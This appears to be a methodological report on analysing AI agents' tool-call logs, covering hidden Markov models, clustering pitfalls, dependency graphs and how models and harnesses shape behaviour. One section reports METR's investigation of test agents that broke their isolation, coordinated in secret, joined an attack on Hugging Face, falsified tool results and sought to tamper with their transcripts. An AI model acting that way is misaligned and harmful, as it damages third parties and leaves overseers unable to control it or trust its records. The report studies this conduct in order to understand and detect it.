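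Once a run has finished, the analyst can also use later actions to reinterpret earlier ones. Based on the actions up to and including the edit, the probability that the agent was fixing was 0.65. The agent then ran a test, which is more likely if it was already fixing, so the probability that it was fixing when it made the edit rises to 0.80. A live monitor would not have seen the later actions, so an analyst should not use probabilities from finished runs to judge how well one would have worked.

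### Fitting the model

In practice, nobody knows the probabilities in advance, so the usual fitting method, the Baum–Welch algorithm, starts from a guess. It works out how likely each state was at each step of every run, then counts transitions and actions in proportion to those likelihoods. If a step was 80% likely to be fixing, its action counts as 0.8 of an action in the fixing state and 0.2 of one in the exploring state. The counts give new probabilities, and the algorithm repeats the process until the probabilities stop changing.

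Each round of Baum–Welch fits the runs at least as well as the one before, but the algorithm can stop at an answer that is better only than similar ones. Analysts therefore start it from many different guesses and keep the best result. But on artificial data, Dai and colleagues found that it still converged slowly and often unreliably, even when they gave it the correct number of states and averaged over several starting points.

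The analyst also has to choose the number of states. An HMM with *M* states and *K* action categories has

(*M* − 1) + *M*(*M* − 1) + *M*(*K* − 1)

free probabilities. The model of exploring and fixing has 7, while one with four states and 13 categories has 63. Extra states can always improve the fit to the runs used for fitting, so a good fit on those runs isn't enough to justify them. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026), a tutorial on logs of people taking tests, recommends two scores that penalise extra parameters:

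AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of free probabilities, *n* the number of observations and *L* the likelihood of the data under the model. Lower scores are better, and BIC penalises extra states more heavily on any log large enough to be useful. *Beyond Self-Regulated Learning Processes* (2025) used both criteria and the likelihood to choose the states of an HMM of how people write with generative AI.

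The algorithm numbers the states but doesn't name them. According to the tutorial, renumbering the states doesn't change the fit, so state 1 in one model may be state 3 in another. The analyst compares states by the actions they produce and then chooses names such as "exploring". A name can suggest more than the probabilities support. For example, in a state with many looks and few edits, the agent might be investigating carefully or might be lost.

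### How long a state lasts

An ordinary HMM makes a strong assumption about how long states last. If the agent stays in a state with probability *p* at each step, the probability that the state lasts exactly *d* steps is

*p*ᵈ⁻¹(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.8, the average stay is five steps, but the most likely length is one step. One step is the most likely length for every value of *p*, because the chance of leaving is the same at every step.

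Agents' phases may not work like this. Suppose an agent always spends between 10 and 20 steps investigating a bug, with an average of 15. An HMM with the same average has *p* = 14/15 and predicts that 46% of investigations end before the tenth step and 25% last beyond the twentieth. When such a model labels a real run, one or two unusual actions can make it switch states, which breaks a long phase into fragments.

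A semi-Markov model fixes this by giving each state its own distribution of durations. When the agent enters a state, the model draws a duration from that distribution, and the state changes only when that time is up. But the model has more parameters to estimate, and estimating a distribution of durations well requires many complete phases.

A "sticky" HMM is a more limited remedy that adds a preference for staying in the current state. This raises the average duration of a state but doesn't change the shape of the distribution, so one step is still the most likely duration. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) compared a sticky model with an ordinary one on patients' statements in therapy sessions, using a language model's division of each session as the reference. The language model was told to ignore minor changes and to start a new state only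 when a clinician would need to change approach, so the reference favours longer states.

### Outside signals and a deployed assistant

Eight searches of arXiv, the preprint server, found no HMM fitted to the tool calls of deployed agents. The searches didn't cover the wider web, and companies may have such models without publishing them. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues come close by inferring unrecorded states from an agent's security tests, but they use the Alergia algorithm instead of an HMM. *FileGram* considered HMMs for dividing up its logs and rejected them because they "require labeled transition data". This is not a good reason to avoid HMMs, because Baum–Welch needs only the sequences and a number of states.

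The nearest example from real use is a model of conversations with Cait, a financial planning assistant made by the company Candidly. The model's states describe the user's engagement, not the assistant's tool calls. *How Candidly Built State-Aware Agent Harnesses with LangSmith* (Levine and Hendershott, 2026) is Candidly's own account of its product, written as a guest post for LangChain, which sells the monitoring software Candidly uses.

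Candidly used an input-output HMM, in which outside signals, called inputs, change the transition probabilities. In the model of exploring and fixing, the probability of switching to fixing is always 0.2. If search results were an input, it might be 0.4 after a search that finds a match and 0.1 after one that finds nothing. In Candidly's model, the inputs are features of Cait's replies, such as how closely a reply continues the topic of the previous one. The user's behaviour, such as message length, indicates the current state.

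Levine and Hendershott fitted the model to thousands of conversations and chose four states:

| State | Share of turns | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 53% | Specific exchanges of moderate length |
| Detailed | 7% | Long messages with financial details |
| Guided | 17% | Short replies, with Cait doing more of the explaining |
| Disengaging | 23% | Short messages that match Cait's replies poorly |

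Resolution rates ranged from about 78% in the most engaged state to about 30% in the disengaging one. Part of this difference may result from how outcomes were labelled. Candidly's rules use explicit frustration and a lack of reply as signs of how a conversation ended, and the behaviour that defines the disengaging state is probably similar to both.

According to Levine and Hendershott, the same reply can have opposite effects in different states. Staying on topic helps an engaged user but, they claim, can keep a disengaging user in that state. The two effects partly cancel out when averaged over all conversations, so an analyst who doesn't separate the states might conclude that staying on topic doesn't matter.

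The post also credits a policy based on the model with reducing the share of disengaging turns from 23% to 11%, but doesn't make clear whether Candidly measured this change or whether it is a projection from the fitted model. Levine and Hendershott explain that the fitted model can't establish the effect because Cait's replies already depend on what the user has written. A reply that often comes before disengagement may therefore be a response to a user who was leaving anyway. The post describes a randomised experiment that could settle the question, but gives no results from it.

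Candidly also suggests that a similar model could help coding agents, but doesn't report having built one. Tests that fail in a new way after each edit might indicate progress, while repeated identical failures might mean the agent is stuck.

### Switching between strategies

Inputs can also affect the actions directly. *Multi-convex Programming for Discrete Latent Factor Models Prototyping* (2025) describes a version, common in neuroscience, in which the hidden state determines how the inputs affect the actions. Each state then represents a way of choosing actions more than a habitual mix of them.

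Venditto, Miller and colleagues developed a model of this kind for 20 rats in *Dynamic reinforcement learning reveals time-dependent shifts in strategy during reward learning* (2024). Each rat chose between two ports. Each of these usually led to its own outcome port, but one time in five it led to the other one. One outcome port gave water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the better port changed without warning. A rat that understood the layout would respond differently to a reward depending on whether it had reached the outcome port by the usual route.

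The researchers call their model a mixture-of-agents HMM, although its "agents" are simple decision rules. One rule plans using the layout, another repeats whatever choice was rewarded, and others capture a tendency to repeat or avoid choices or outcomes regardless of reward. A fifth captures a preference for one side. Each rule *a* gives a value *Q*ₐ(*y*) to choice *y*, and hidden state *z* gives the rule a weight *β*. The probability of choosing *y* is proportional to

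exp(Σₐ *β*(*z*, *a*) *Q*ₐ(*y*))

so a change of state changes how much each rule counts. A model with fixed weights would describe a rat that plans for an hour and then acts out of habit as a rat that always does a bit of both.

The fitted states followed a typical order. At the start of a session, the rats tended to seek out the outcome port they hadn't recently visited. They then planned most heavily, and towards the end they planned less and repeated their choices more. Venditto and colleagues interpret this as exploration, then exploitation, then a loss of interest, perhaps because the rats were no longer thirsty.

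An analyst could build a similar model of a coding agent, with rules such as "repeat the last kind of action that succeeded" or "open the file named in the latest error". The hidden state would show when the agent stopped responding to errors, even if its mix of reads and edits stayed the same.

### Tests of a fitted state

A fitted state may be only a convenient summary, since an algorithm set to find three states will return three whatever the data. If a log mixes runs that are mostly reading with runs that are mostly editing, a two-state HMM would fit it well even though no agent ever switched between the two. An analyst can catch this mistake by checking how often the inferred state changes within a run, but other mistakes need other tests.

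Testing predictions on held-out data shows whether the states capture anything that recurs. The analyst should compare the HMM's predictions with those of a transition matrix and of a second matrix that uses the previous two actions, because almost any HMM will beat a model that ignores order. In the rat study, the baseline was the same model with a single state, and adding states gave consistent but small improvements. Two states raised the average probability given to the rats' actual choices by 0.77 percentage points, three by 1.15 and four by 1.37, with no significant gain after that. Venditto and colleagues nevertheless kept three states because the fourth mostly picked out differences between individual rats, so the number was partly chosen for the reader's convenience.

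Dai and colleagues showed sequences from artificial HMMs to ordinary language models without training them on the task, and on many of the sequences the models' predictions came close to the theoretical best. A language model can therefore serve as a more demanding comparison for a fitted HMM. If it predicts an agent's next action much better than the HMM does, the HMM has probably missed some structure. The language model wouldn't show what that structure is, since it predicts the next action without listing any states.

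Another test is to recover known states from simulated data. The analyst uses the fitted model to generate an artificial log of the same size as the real one, fits a new model to it, and checks whether the new model recovers the original probabilities. Venditto and colleagues did this five times for each rat and recovered the parameters fairly reliably. If the test fails, the log is too small or the model too complicated. Passing shows only that the method would find such states if they existed. The artificial runs used to test the absorbing chain had the same limit.

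To check that the states don't depend on a lucky starting point or a few odd runs, the analyst refits the model from different initial guesses and on different halves of the data, then matches the states across fits by the actions they produce. Candidly rejected a five-state model partly because it didn't yield a consistent extra state. Venditto and colleagues went further and fitted a different kind of HMM, which used the rats' recent choices and rewards without any learning rules, and got very similar states at similar times.

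The best evidence for a hidden state comes from records that were not used to fit the model. The states inferred from the rats' choices also predicted changes in their response times and in the activity of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area involved in evaluating outcomes. For a deployed agent, an analyst could check the inferred states against the time between calls or the user's interruptions. If users interrupted more often when the agent was classified as "stuck", that state would carry information beyond the labels used to fit the model.

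Even a state that passed all these tests would not be an observation of the language model's internals, because the harness or the task can produce the same pattern. For example, if a harness forbids edits until the agent has written a plan, an HMM will probably find an exploring state and a fixing state whichever language model the agent uses.

Machine learning researchers also use "hidden state" for the numbers that a language model computes in its internal layers, which adds to the confusion. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term this way. It records these numbers during benchmark runs and trains simple classifiers to predict properties of the agent's program from them. As a check, it retrains the classifiers on shuffled labels, which should make accurate prediction impossible. Researchers can measure these numbers directly, although what they mean is an open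 question. By contrast, an analyst can only infer the hidden state of an HMM from what the agent did.

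## Structure that shows only across many runs

Transition matrices and hidden Markov models follow a run one step at a time, so they miss several kinds of structure. Runs may fall into groups that use different strategies, which an analyst can see only by comparing runs. A call may depend on a result from forty calls earlier but not on the call just before it. When many agents work at once, an agent may be acting on a message whose author appears only in another agent's log.

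### Patterns proposed by a language model

Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, looked for recurring behaviour in 2,981 benchmark runs. In all of them, Google's Gemini 3 Flash operated ordinary software through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Fixed rules do poorly on such logs because most calls are clicks or keystrokes, and a click can open a menu or delete a record. The researchers used a language model instead, in three stages:

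1. **Summarise.** The model reads one run, divides it into phases and describes the agent's behaviour in its own words. It gets no list of categories and isn't told whether the run succeeded.
2. **Propose patterns.** The researchers shuffle the summaries into batches that mix different applications. The model lists the behaviours that recur in each batch, without naming any application or button, and a final pass merges overlapping patterns. This left 15.
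3. **Match.** The model receives each summary again, together with the 15 patterns, and marks which of them are present.

Hiding the outcome makes the model less likely to describe a run as confused merely because it failed, although a summary that ends with the agent running out of steps still reveals the outcome. Mixing applications in each batch prevents patterns that are specific to one application, such as a pattern about an image editor's layers menu. It also means that a strategy useful in only one application will probably never become a pattern.

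One of the 15 patterns is the retry loop, in which the agent repeats actions that have had no effect. Retry loops were much more common in failed runs. Other patterns include exploring the interface, checking completed work, and switching from the graphical program to a command line or another tool. About 75% of runs included a check and about 34% included a switch, based on the published rates weighted by the number of passed and failed runs.

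The third stage uses the summaries, not the logs, so it can't detect anything a summary left out. Aggarwal and colleagues also estimate what fraction of each run's steps shows a pattern, and those estimates depend on how well the summary accounts for the steps. They compared the automatic marking of 60 runs with human judgements, but report no similar check of the 15 patterns.

Working in batches also hides rare behaviour. With 50 summaries per batch, the 2,981 runs would make about 60 batches. If three runs shared an unusual strategy, the chance that any two of them landed in the same batch would be only about 5%. Otherwise, each would be in a separate batch, and no batch would contain evidence that the strategy recurred.

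### Clusters of answers

One run can show several of the 15 patterns, whereas a clustering algorithm puts each run in exactly one group. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) uses clustering to find ambiguous instructions. In its small worked example, an agent decides whether a user may open a protected resource. Its instructions are to reject users who are "unauthorized and untrusted", which could mean users who are both or users who are either. The researchers asked the agent 100 times about the same user, who was authorised but untrusted, and got 98 valid runs.

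A separate model turns each final answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then places *k* centres among the answers, assigns each answer to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Of the five clusters it produced, one had 58 answers that allowed access unless the user was both unauthorised and untrusted, another had 37 refusals, and the other three had one answer each. A single run shows only one reading of the instructions, so the ambiguity appears only when the runs are compared.

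These clusters group runs by their answers, so two runs could make the same calls and end up in different clusters. To group runs by strategy, an analyst would have to cluster something that describes the actions, such as each run's transition matrix or the list of patterns it contains. The example is also most of the evidence for the clustering step, which David and colleagues skipped in their benchmark experiments because the benchmarks already labelled each run as a pass or a failure.

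### Groups in random data

Clustering, like fitting hidden states, returns groups even when the data has none. Suppose that across 1,000 runs, the share of calls that read a file is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. These runs form no groups, but k-means with *k* = 2 will still split them at about 50%, into one group averaging 25% reads and another averaging 75%. An analyst might mistake these for two strategies.

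The usual ways of choosing *k* offer little protection. K-means measures the spread of its groups by summing the squared distance from each item to its group's centre. For evenly spread data, *k* groups reduce this total to 1/*k*² of its original value, so two groups remove 75% of it, three remove 89% and four remove 94%. David and colleagues chose *k* in their example by looking for an "elbow", the point after which extra groups reduce the total only a little. The evenly spread runs would seem to have an elbow at two.

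Predicting the groups from other features can be equally misleading. After clustering, Semantic Feature Analysis trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict a run's cluster from features such as whether the text contains a refusal. But for the step that writes the answer, the features and the clusters come from the same text. With the evenly spread runs, just asking whether the share of reads is above half would predict the groups almost perfectly.

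Resampling is a useful first check. The analyst clusters many random samples of the runs and counts how often two runs from the same original cluster are grouped together again. Very small clusters usually do badly. If the analyst draws 98 runs with replacement from the 98 in the access example, each run is missing from about 37% of the samples, and so is any cluster containing only that run. David and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't repeated their analysis on resampled runs, so they can't say whether the same features and rules would emerge. Stability isn't enough, though, because the evenly spread runs would also pass, since the cut falls near 50% in every large sample.

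Shuffling can test action sequences for order, and it can also show what clustering produces when there are no groups. For the 15 patterns, each run is a row of yes-or-no entries, one per pattern, and shuffling each column separately makes the combinations of patterns random. If the real groups are no tighter than those from the shuffled table, the analyst has no evidence of groups. When there is only one measurement per run, such as the share of reads, shuffling would only reorder the runs, so the analyst has to compare the real data with artificial data spread evenly over the same range.

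Groups that pass the comparison with shuffled data may still not be strategies. Long runs have more chances to show each pattern, so clustering might just sort runs by length. Shuffling only among runs of similar length would reveal this. If the log mixes several models or harnesses, the groups may reflect which model or harness produced each run.

Blind human review tests whether a group means anything to someone who doesn't know how it was made. A reviewer could see three runs, two from one group and one from another, and pick the odd one out. In 30 trials, a reviewer who guessed would average 10 correct answers and would get 16 or more only about 2% of the time. An analyst can also use chance as a baseline for patterns named by a language model, by splitting the runs into two random halves and asking the model how they differ. If it describes a convincing strategic difference, its descriptions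 of the real groups are less credible.

### Links between distant steps

The order of calls often doesn't show which ones are related. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTrails* that adjacent calls may be unrelated, and that a later call may reuse something the agent produced many steps earlier. Their prototype turns a log into a dependency graph that links each call to the results it used.

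The invented log below comes from an agent that is both repairing the shop program and preparing a sales chart for a manager.

| Call | Action | Argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read | cart.py | contents of cart.py |
| 2 | query | last month's sales | sales.csv |
| 3 | edit | cart.py | saved |
| 4 | plot | sales.csv | chart.png |
| 5 | test | test_cart.py | all tests pass |
| 6 | mail | chart.png | sent |

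A transition matrix would count read–query, query–edit, edit–plot, plot–test and test–mail, but the calls in these pairs are adjacent only because of timing. The real links are read–edit, edit–test, query–plot and plot–mail, and none of them joins adjacent calls.

More data would not remove the problem. There are 20 ways to interleave the two jobs without changing the order of steps within either, and the test comes directly after the edit in 10 of them. If all 20 are equally common, an agent whose next repair step after an edit is always a test would appear to test its edits only half the time. The matrix would also contain transitions from editing to querying, plotting and mailing.

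Wu and colleagues rebuild the links in stages, beginning with exact evidence. From each result, the software extracts identifying strings, such as file names, paths, web addresses and storage identifiers. It then links result *j* to call *i* if

*K*(*j*) ∩ *refs*(*i*) ≠ ∅ and *j* < *i*

where *K*(*j*) is the set of strings that identify the result and *refs*(*i*) is the set of references in the later call's arguments. In the invented log, sales.csv links the query to the plot, and chart.png links the plot to the mail. If the result of the read includes the file's path, cart.py links the read to the edit.

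This rule misses the link between the edit and the test, because the test's argument is test_cart.py. The next stage collects weaker evidence, such as shared values, search terms and column names, and stores these matches as candidates rather than facts. A language model then proposes changes to the draft graph. The software accepts a change only if it refers to calls and results that exist, follows their order in time and fits the graph's format. Each link records how it was made, so an analyst can discard the model's suggestions and keep the exact matches.

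Once the links are in place, the invented log separates into two chains, and the analyst can compute a transition matrix for each. If both jobs used the same file, such as a shared settings file, the chains would join and be harder to separate.

The graph also shows computations that split and recombine. In one benchmark run, an agent calculated a property of a hypothetical hydrogen atom. It computed one constant from several independent quantities, used that constant in two separate energy calculations, and then combined the results. The log lists these calls one after another, so a reader would have to find the shared constant among the outputs.

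To compare several runs, Wu and colleagues cluster calls that have similar tools, inputs, outputs and positions in their graphs, then merge each cluster into one node. The joined graph records how many runs contributed to each node and link. In three test runs of a data-analysis agent, the highest-scoring run followed a direct path from loading the data to the final analysis, while the other two made extra calls that led away from it. Three runs are far too few to show that such detours lower scores. The merging step also needs the same checks as any other clustering.

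Evidence that the links are correct is still limited. The researchers marked the correct links by hand in 10 runs, a total of 234 links. They call the first results promising but give no error rates, and the full evaluation is still under way. Even a method with a perfect score would find only the dependencies that leave a trace in the log. If the agent reads a warning in cart.py and then decides not to email a customer, no file name or value in the log connects the two.

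### Messages between test agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can exploit known flaws in software. The agents were not deployed, and each was supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed public account of the agents' logs is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked on the logs with a researcher from Redwood Research over six days at OpenAI's offices.

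One of their two kinds of data was a copy of the main message board, which the agents had improvised in a shared software store. It held about 1.2 million entries, but 87% of these were fragments of files that agents had split up to post them. The fragments made about 5,900 files once reassembled, so counting raw entries would have made it look as if the agents did little except share files. Fixed rules sorted most of the remaining readable messages by their opening words. Just over half shared information or ideas, and 27% were questions or requests.

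The other source was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning. Their coverage depended heavily on how OpenAI chose them. The first 285 came from a search for signs of the intrusion, and OpenAI later estimated that they covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. A broader search, for any agent that had used the board, supplied most of the rest. To check the coverage of the larger set, METR drew 100 random messages and had AI agents search the transcripts for the author of each. The search found the exact call for 93 messages and the probable author, but not the call, for another six. METR concluded that its transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, though a sample of 100 can't by itself rule out a figure slightly below 95%. Many transcripts had gaps or ended early, so they recorded a smaller share of the activity, a little over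 90%.

### Rebuilding who influenced whom

An agent's transcript shows that it read a message, but you need the other transcripts to find out who wrote the message and who else acted on it. METR had a language model list the most important messages that the agent wrote and read in each stretch of every transcript. Matching the two lists produced a network of writers and readers. The model also scored each reading from 1 to 5 by how much it changed what the reader did.

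The network showed chains of delegation. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs (30%), the agent had at some point received work from one coordinating agent, sometimes through other agents. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be between 15% and 49%.

The investigators also had to rebuild the order of events, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by asking the computer for the date, and estimated the times of the steps in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The known times tend to come in clusters, so the test gives little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without one.

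When logs share a common clock, an event that looks ordinary in one log can turn out to be part of a pattern. One evening, an agent warned the others to stop an experiment on their own tool-calling software because the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the preceding five minutes. That was the most in any five-minute period over 16 hours, and the next highest number was four. On its own, each of the seven transcripts would show only a run that ended. METR didn't have time to confirm that the experiment had caused the agents to stop.

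Similar behaviour alone does not prove that agents influenced one another. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same unreleased model, and many had the same or similar tasks, so they could have had the same idea independently. At least three agents seem to have found a way to falsify tool results before the widely shared version appeared on the board. The evidence of influence is stronger where an agent read a particular message and then said in its reasoning that it was changing plans, as some did when they joined the attack.

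### What METR could not settle

The log was partly unreliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but better falsification would have been harder to find. The agents also communicated through channels that the copy of the board didn't include. METR believes those channels carried a small minority of the messages.

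Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so people could read only a fraction of the material. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour. One of these searches produced the estimate of 700 attackers. The results depended on how the definitions were worded. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser definitions gave about 50%.

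The model also made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and it described one deceptive act without making the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident that it would have detected them.

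Other questions were outside the agreed scope, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a broader pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks some outside process probably shut them down, but it did not examine the ends of those transcripts. It also does not know whether the agents would have achieved their aims if they had kept running.

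## How context shapes the actions

An action's context is everything around it that affects it, including the task, the harness, the available tools, the user and the agent's earlier steps. A transition matrix takes account of only one of these, the step just before. An agent's behaviour is context-dependent if the probability of its next action still varies with the task, harness, tools or user once the analyst knows the earlier steps. If *a* is the next action, *h* the earlier steps and *c* the rest of the context, then

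*p*(*a* | *h*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *h*) *p*(*a* | *h*, *c*)

where the sum runs over every context. Analysts who pool all their runs estimate the left-hand side. It depends on how the agent behaves in each context and on how common each context is, so it can change even if the agent does exactly what it did before.

### When the mix of work changes

Suppose a coding agent reads six files per edit when debugging and one when writing routine code. In March, debugging accounts for 80% of its edits, so it averages 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1, or 5.0 reads per edit. In April, debugging accounts for 20% of its edits, and the average falls to 2.0. An analyst who has only the totals might conclude that the agent has become careless about reading code before changing it, although it still handles each kind of work the same way.

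A shift in the mix of work can also hide a real change in the agent's behaviour. Suppose that in April a new model version reads more files per edit in both kinds of work, 7 in debugging and 1.5 in routine code. The overall ratio still falls from 5.0 to 2.6, because routine code now makes up more of the work. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Pooling different kinds of runs can even make an agent's actions look dependent on each other when they aren't. Suppose that every call is either a read or an edit, and that the agent chooses each one without regard to the call before. Reads make up six in seven calls in debugging runs and half of the calls in routine ones. If each kind of run supplies half of the calls in the log, a read will follow a read 73% of the time but follow an edit only 58% of the time. The previous action helps predict the next one only because it is a clue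 to which kind of run the analyst is looking at. This effect may account for some of the regularity that analysts find in pooled logs using entropy measures.

### One graph for four models

Researchers have studied the model and the harness more than any other part of the context, and they disagree about which matters more. Cho and colleagues argue that the harness matters more. They used tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) attempted the same tasks with the same tools. A single transition graph built from all four models' runs had a replay fitness of 1.000 on each model's runs.

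That result was almost guaranteed, because the pooled graph contains nearly every transition that any of the models made. A harder test builds the graph from one model's runs and replays another model's runs on it. In that test, average fitness was 0.962 for the airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so the models evidently move between mostly the same pairs of actions. The models' separate graphs share a core of 80% to 92% of their transitions, so Cho and colleagues slightly overstate the similarity when they describe the models as "differing only in transition probabilities".

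The comparison also never changed the harness while keeping the tasks the same. The four models behaved alike in one setting, but the tasks could be the reason. A request to change a flight has to begin with finding the booking in any harness. Cho and colleagues replayed runs from one dataset on graphs built from another, and fitness fell to between 0.00 and 0.51. But those datasets differ in their tasks, tools and labels, and a graph can't replay a label it doesn't contain.

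### Recognising an agent from its runs

Fingerprinting, which tries to identify an agent from its behaviour alone, can test whether different models behave differently in the same harness. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) used runs by ten agents on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. A classifier trained on some of the runs named the right agent for 85.7% of the others, which the paper's conclusion rounds up to "near 90%". The paper gives the chance rate as 11.1%, which is the rate for guessing among nine agents rather than ten. Putting all the runs on a given task in either the training set or the test set changed the accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, so the classifier wasn't relying on having seen the tasks before.

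However, each of these agents is a model in a harness, and the classifier may be recognising either. Seven of the ten ran in SWE-agent, and the other three each had their own harness. One of those three, Agentless, follows the same procedure of about 13 steps for every task, so recognising it reveals nothing about its model. Among the agents that ran in SWE-agent, Claude 4 was easy to identify, and 60% of its transitions went from one file read to another, but the classifier often confused GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus.

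Oderinwale also measured how far apart the agents' habits were, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two agents whose actions have distributions *p* and *q*, it is

JSD(*p*, *q*) = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − ½*H*(*p*) − ½*H*(*q*)

where *H* is entropy. It is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if the agents have no actions in common. If one agent reads 80% of the time and edits 20%, and another does the reverse, the divergence is about 0.28 bits.

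| Comparison | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|
| A model and a smaller one trained on its runs | 0.250 |
| Models of the same family from different generations | 0.518 |
| The same model in two harnesses | 0.533 |

On these figures, moving a model to another harness changes its behaviour about as much as replacing it with a newer or older model from the same family. The harness figure may be unusually high, though, because Claude 3.5 was the only model that ran in two harnesses, and one of them, Agentless, follows a fixed procedure.

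A much larger study also used benchmark runs. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 runs from 125 configurations on SWE-rebench, another collection of coding tasks. Each configuration is a model with its harness and settings, such as how much reasoning it is told to do. The study summarised each configuration's behaviour in eight numbers. Four gave the relative frequency of exploring, reading, changing code and testing. The other four described how varied the actions were, how often the agent switched tools, whether it inspected its changes, and whether it stopped without verifying them. The summaries did not use outcomes, run lengths or tool names.

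The researchers then split 413 code repositories in half and computed a profile for each configuration in each half. For 85.1% of the profiles, the closest match in the other half came from the same configuration, compared with 0.9% by chance. But the configurations had not all attempted the same tasks, so some profiles may match because the tasks were similar.

A smaller comparison avoids most of this problem. Sixteen configurations each attempted the same 111 tasks five times, in five programming languages. Badertdinov and Golubev built profiles from three of the languages and matched them against the other two. Using 12 features, they identified the right configuration 90.3% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. These habits are evidently not specific to one programming language, though they could come from the harness or a setting as well as from the model.

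A study has to keep the harness fixed to isolate the model. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) wanted to check whether a service supplies the model it advertises. They designed coding tasks to reveal whether an agent verifies an edit, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when a specification and a test conflict. They gave these tasks to 24 models in three harnesses and identified the model correctly in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the harness. Balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, was about 80% when the trial also included models without reference runs.

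This is good evidence that models differ even when the harness and tasks are the same. But Wang and colleagues collected separate reference runs for each harness, because they expected a model's behaviour to change with the harness. Their results therefore don't show that a model keeps a recognisable style in a new harness.

### Shared transitions at different rates

One transition graph can fit several models, even if an analyst could tell them apart by how often they make each transition. Suppose that after a test, one model edits 70% of the time and reads a file 30% of the time, while another does the opposite. Both models make the same two transitions, so they have the same graph, and each model's runs have perfect fitness on it. If an analyst saw one such choice and guessed the model more likely to make it, the guess would be right 70% of the time. With eleven independent choices from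 the same model, a guess based on the more frequent action would be right 92% of the time.

Fingerprinting depends heavily on how often an agent makes each transition, which replay fitness does not take into account. Cho and colleagues' own results show the difference. They trained classifiers to predict failure from features that included how surprising a run's transitions were. The average AUROC was 0.877 when the training and test runs came from the same model, but 0.786 when they came from different models, even though the graphs had barely changed.

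The kind of task probably also affects how much models differ in their actions. A customer-service agent has a short list of tools and a policy to follow, so different models have few ways to act differently. A coding agent with a command line can take almost any action in any order. Finding that one graph fits four models on airline bookings is therefore little reason to expect the same on open-ended programming.

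### The same model in different harnesses

*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at the reverse case, in which the model stays the same and the harness changes. The researchers collected 64,380 SWE-bench runs from 126 configurations and 43 harnesses, which they call frameworks. Three of the models each ran in six to eight harnesses. The harness accounted for 17% to 90% of the variation in what the agents did, depending on the model and the measure of behaviour. Most of the differences remained when the researchers compared runs on the same task.

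Ma and colleagues also compared harness effects with model effects among configurations whose runs had a similar shape. The harness explained more of the variation in 44 of 63 comparisons, but among configurations with long runs that kept exploring throughout, the model explained more in 12 of 18. A loose harness presumably leaves more of the decisions to the model.

Some differences in an agent's behaviour between harnesses are only in how it carries out an action. In Badertdinov and Golubev's data, Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with a dedicated editing tool in a general-purpose harness and 92% in Claude Code. An analyst who labels actions by tool name could mistake this for a new habit.

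An agent's settings also affect its actions. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from the lowest level tested to the highest, its average number of actions rose from 31 to 54. The agent inspected its changes after the last edit in 13% of runs at the lowest level and 67% at the highest. Yet reads made up between 23% and 25% of its actions at every level, so a simple breakdown by category would have missed most of the change. If a log doesn't record the setting, someone reading it could mistake runs at these two levels for runs of two different models.

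Harnesses on a public leaderboard differ in their instructions, tools and limits all at once, so comparing them doesn't show which part matters. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, changed only the tools. They gave three models 65 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Live and had each model attempt every task ten times with each of six sets of tools, 11,700 runs in all. The tools offered much the same capabilities in different forms:

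- a command line alone
- a command line plus simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files
- a command line plus a search tool that accepts questions in ordinary language
- Python code in place of separate tool calls
- a command line plus a tool for recording hypotheses
- a command line plus a scratchpad for notes

Each model solved about as many tasks with one set of tools as with another, but behaved differently. With the ordinary-language search tool, agents explored over 11% more files, even though the tool only ran command-line searches for them. The tools for hypotheses and notes had little effect.

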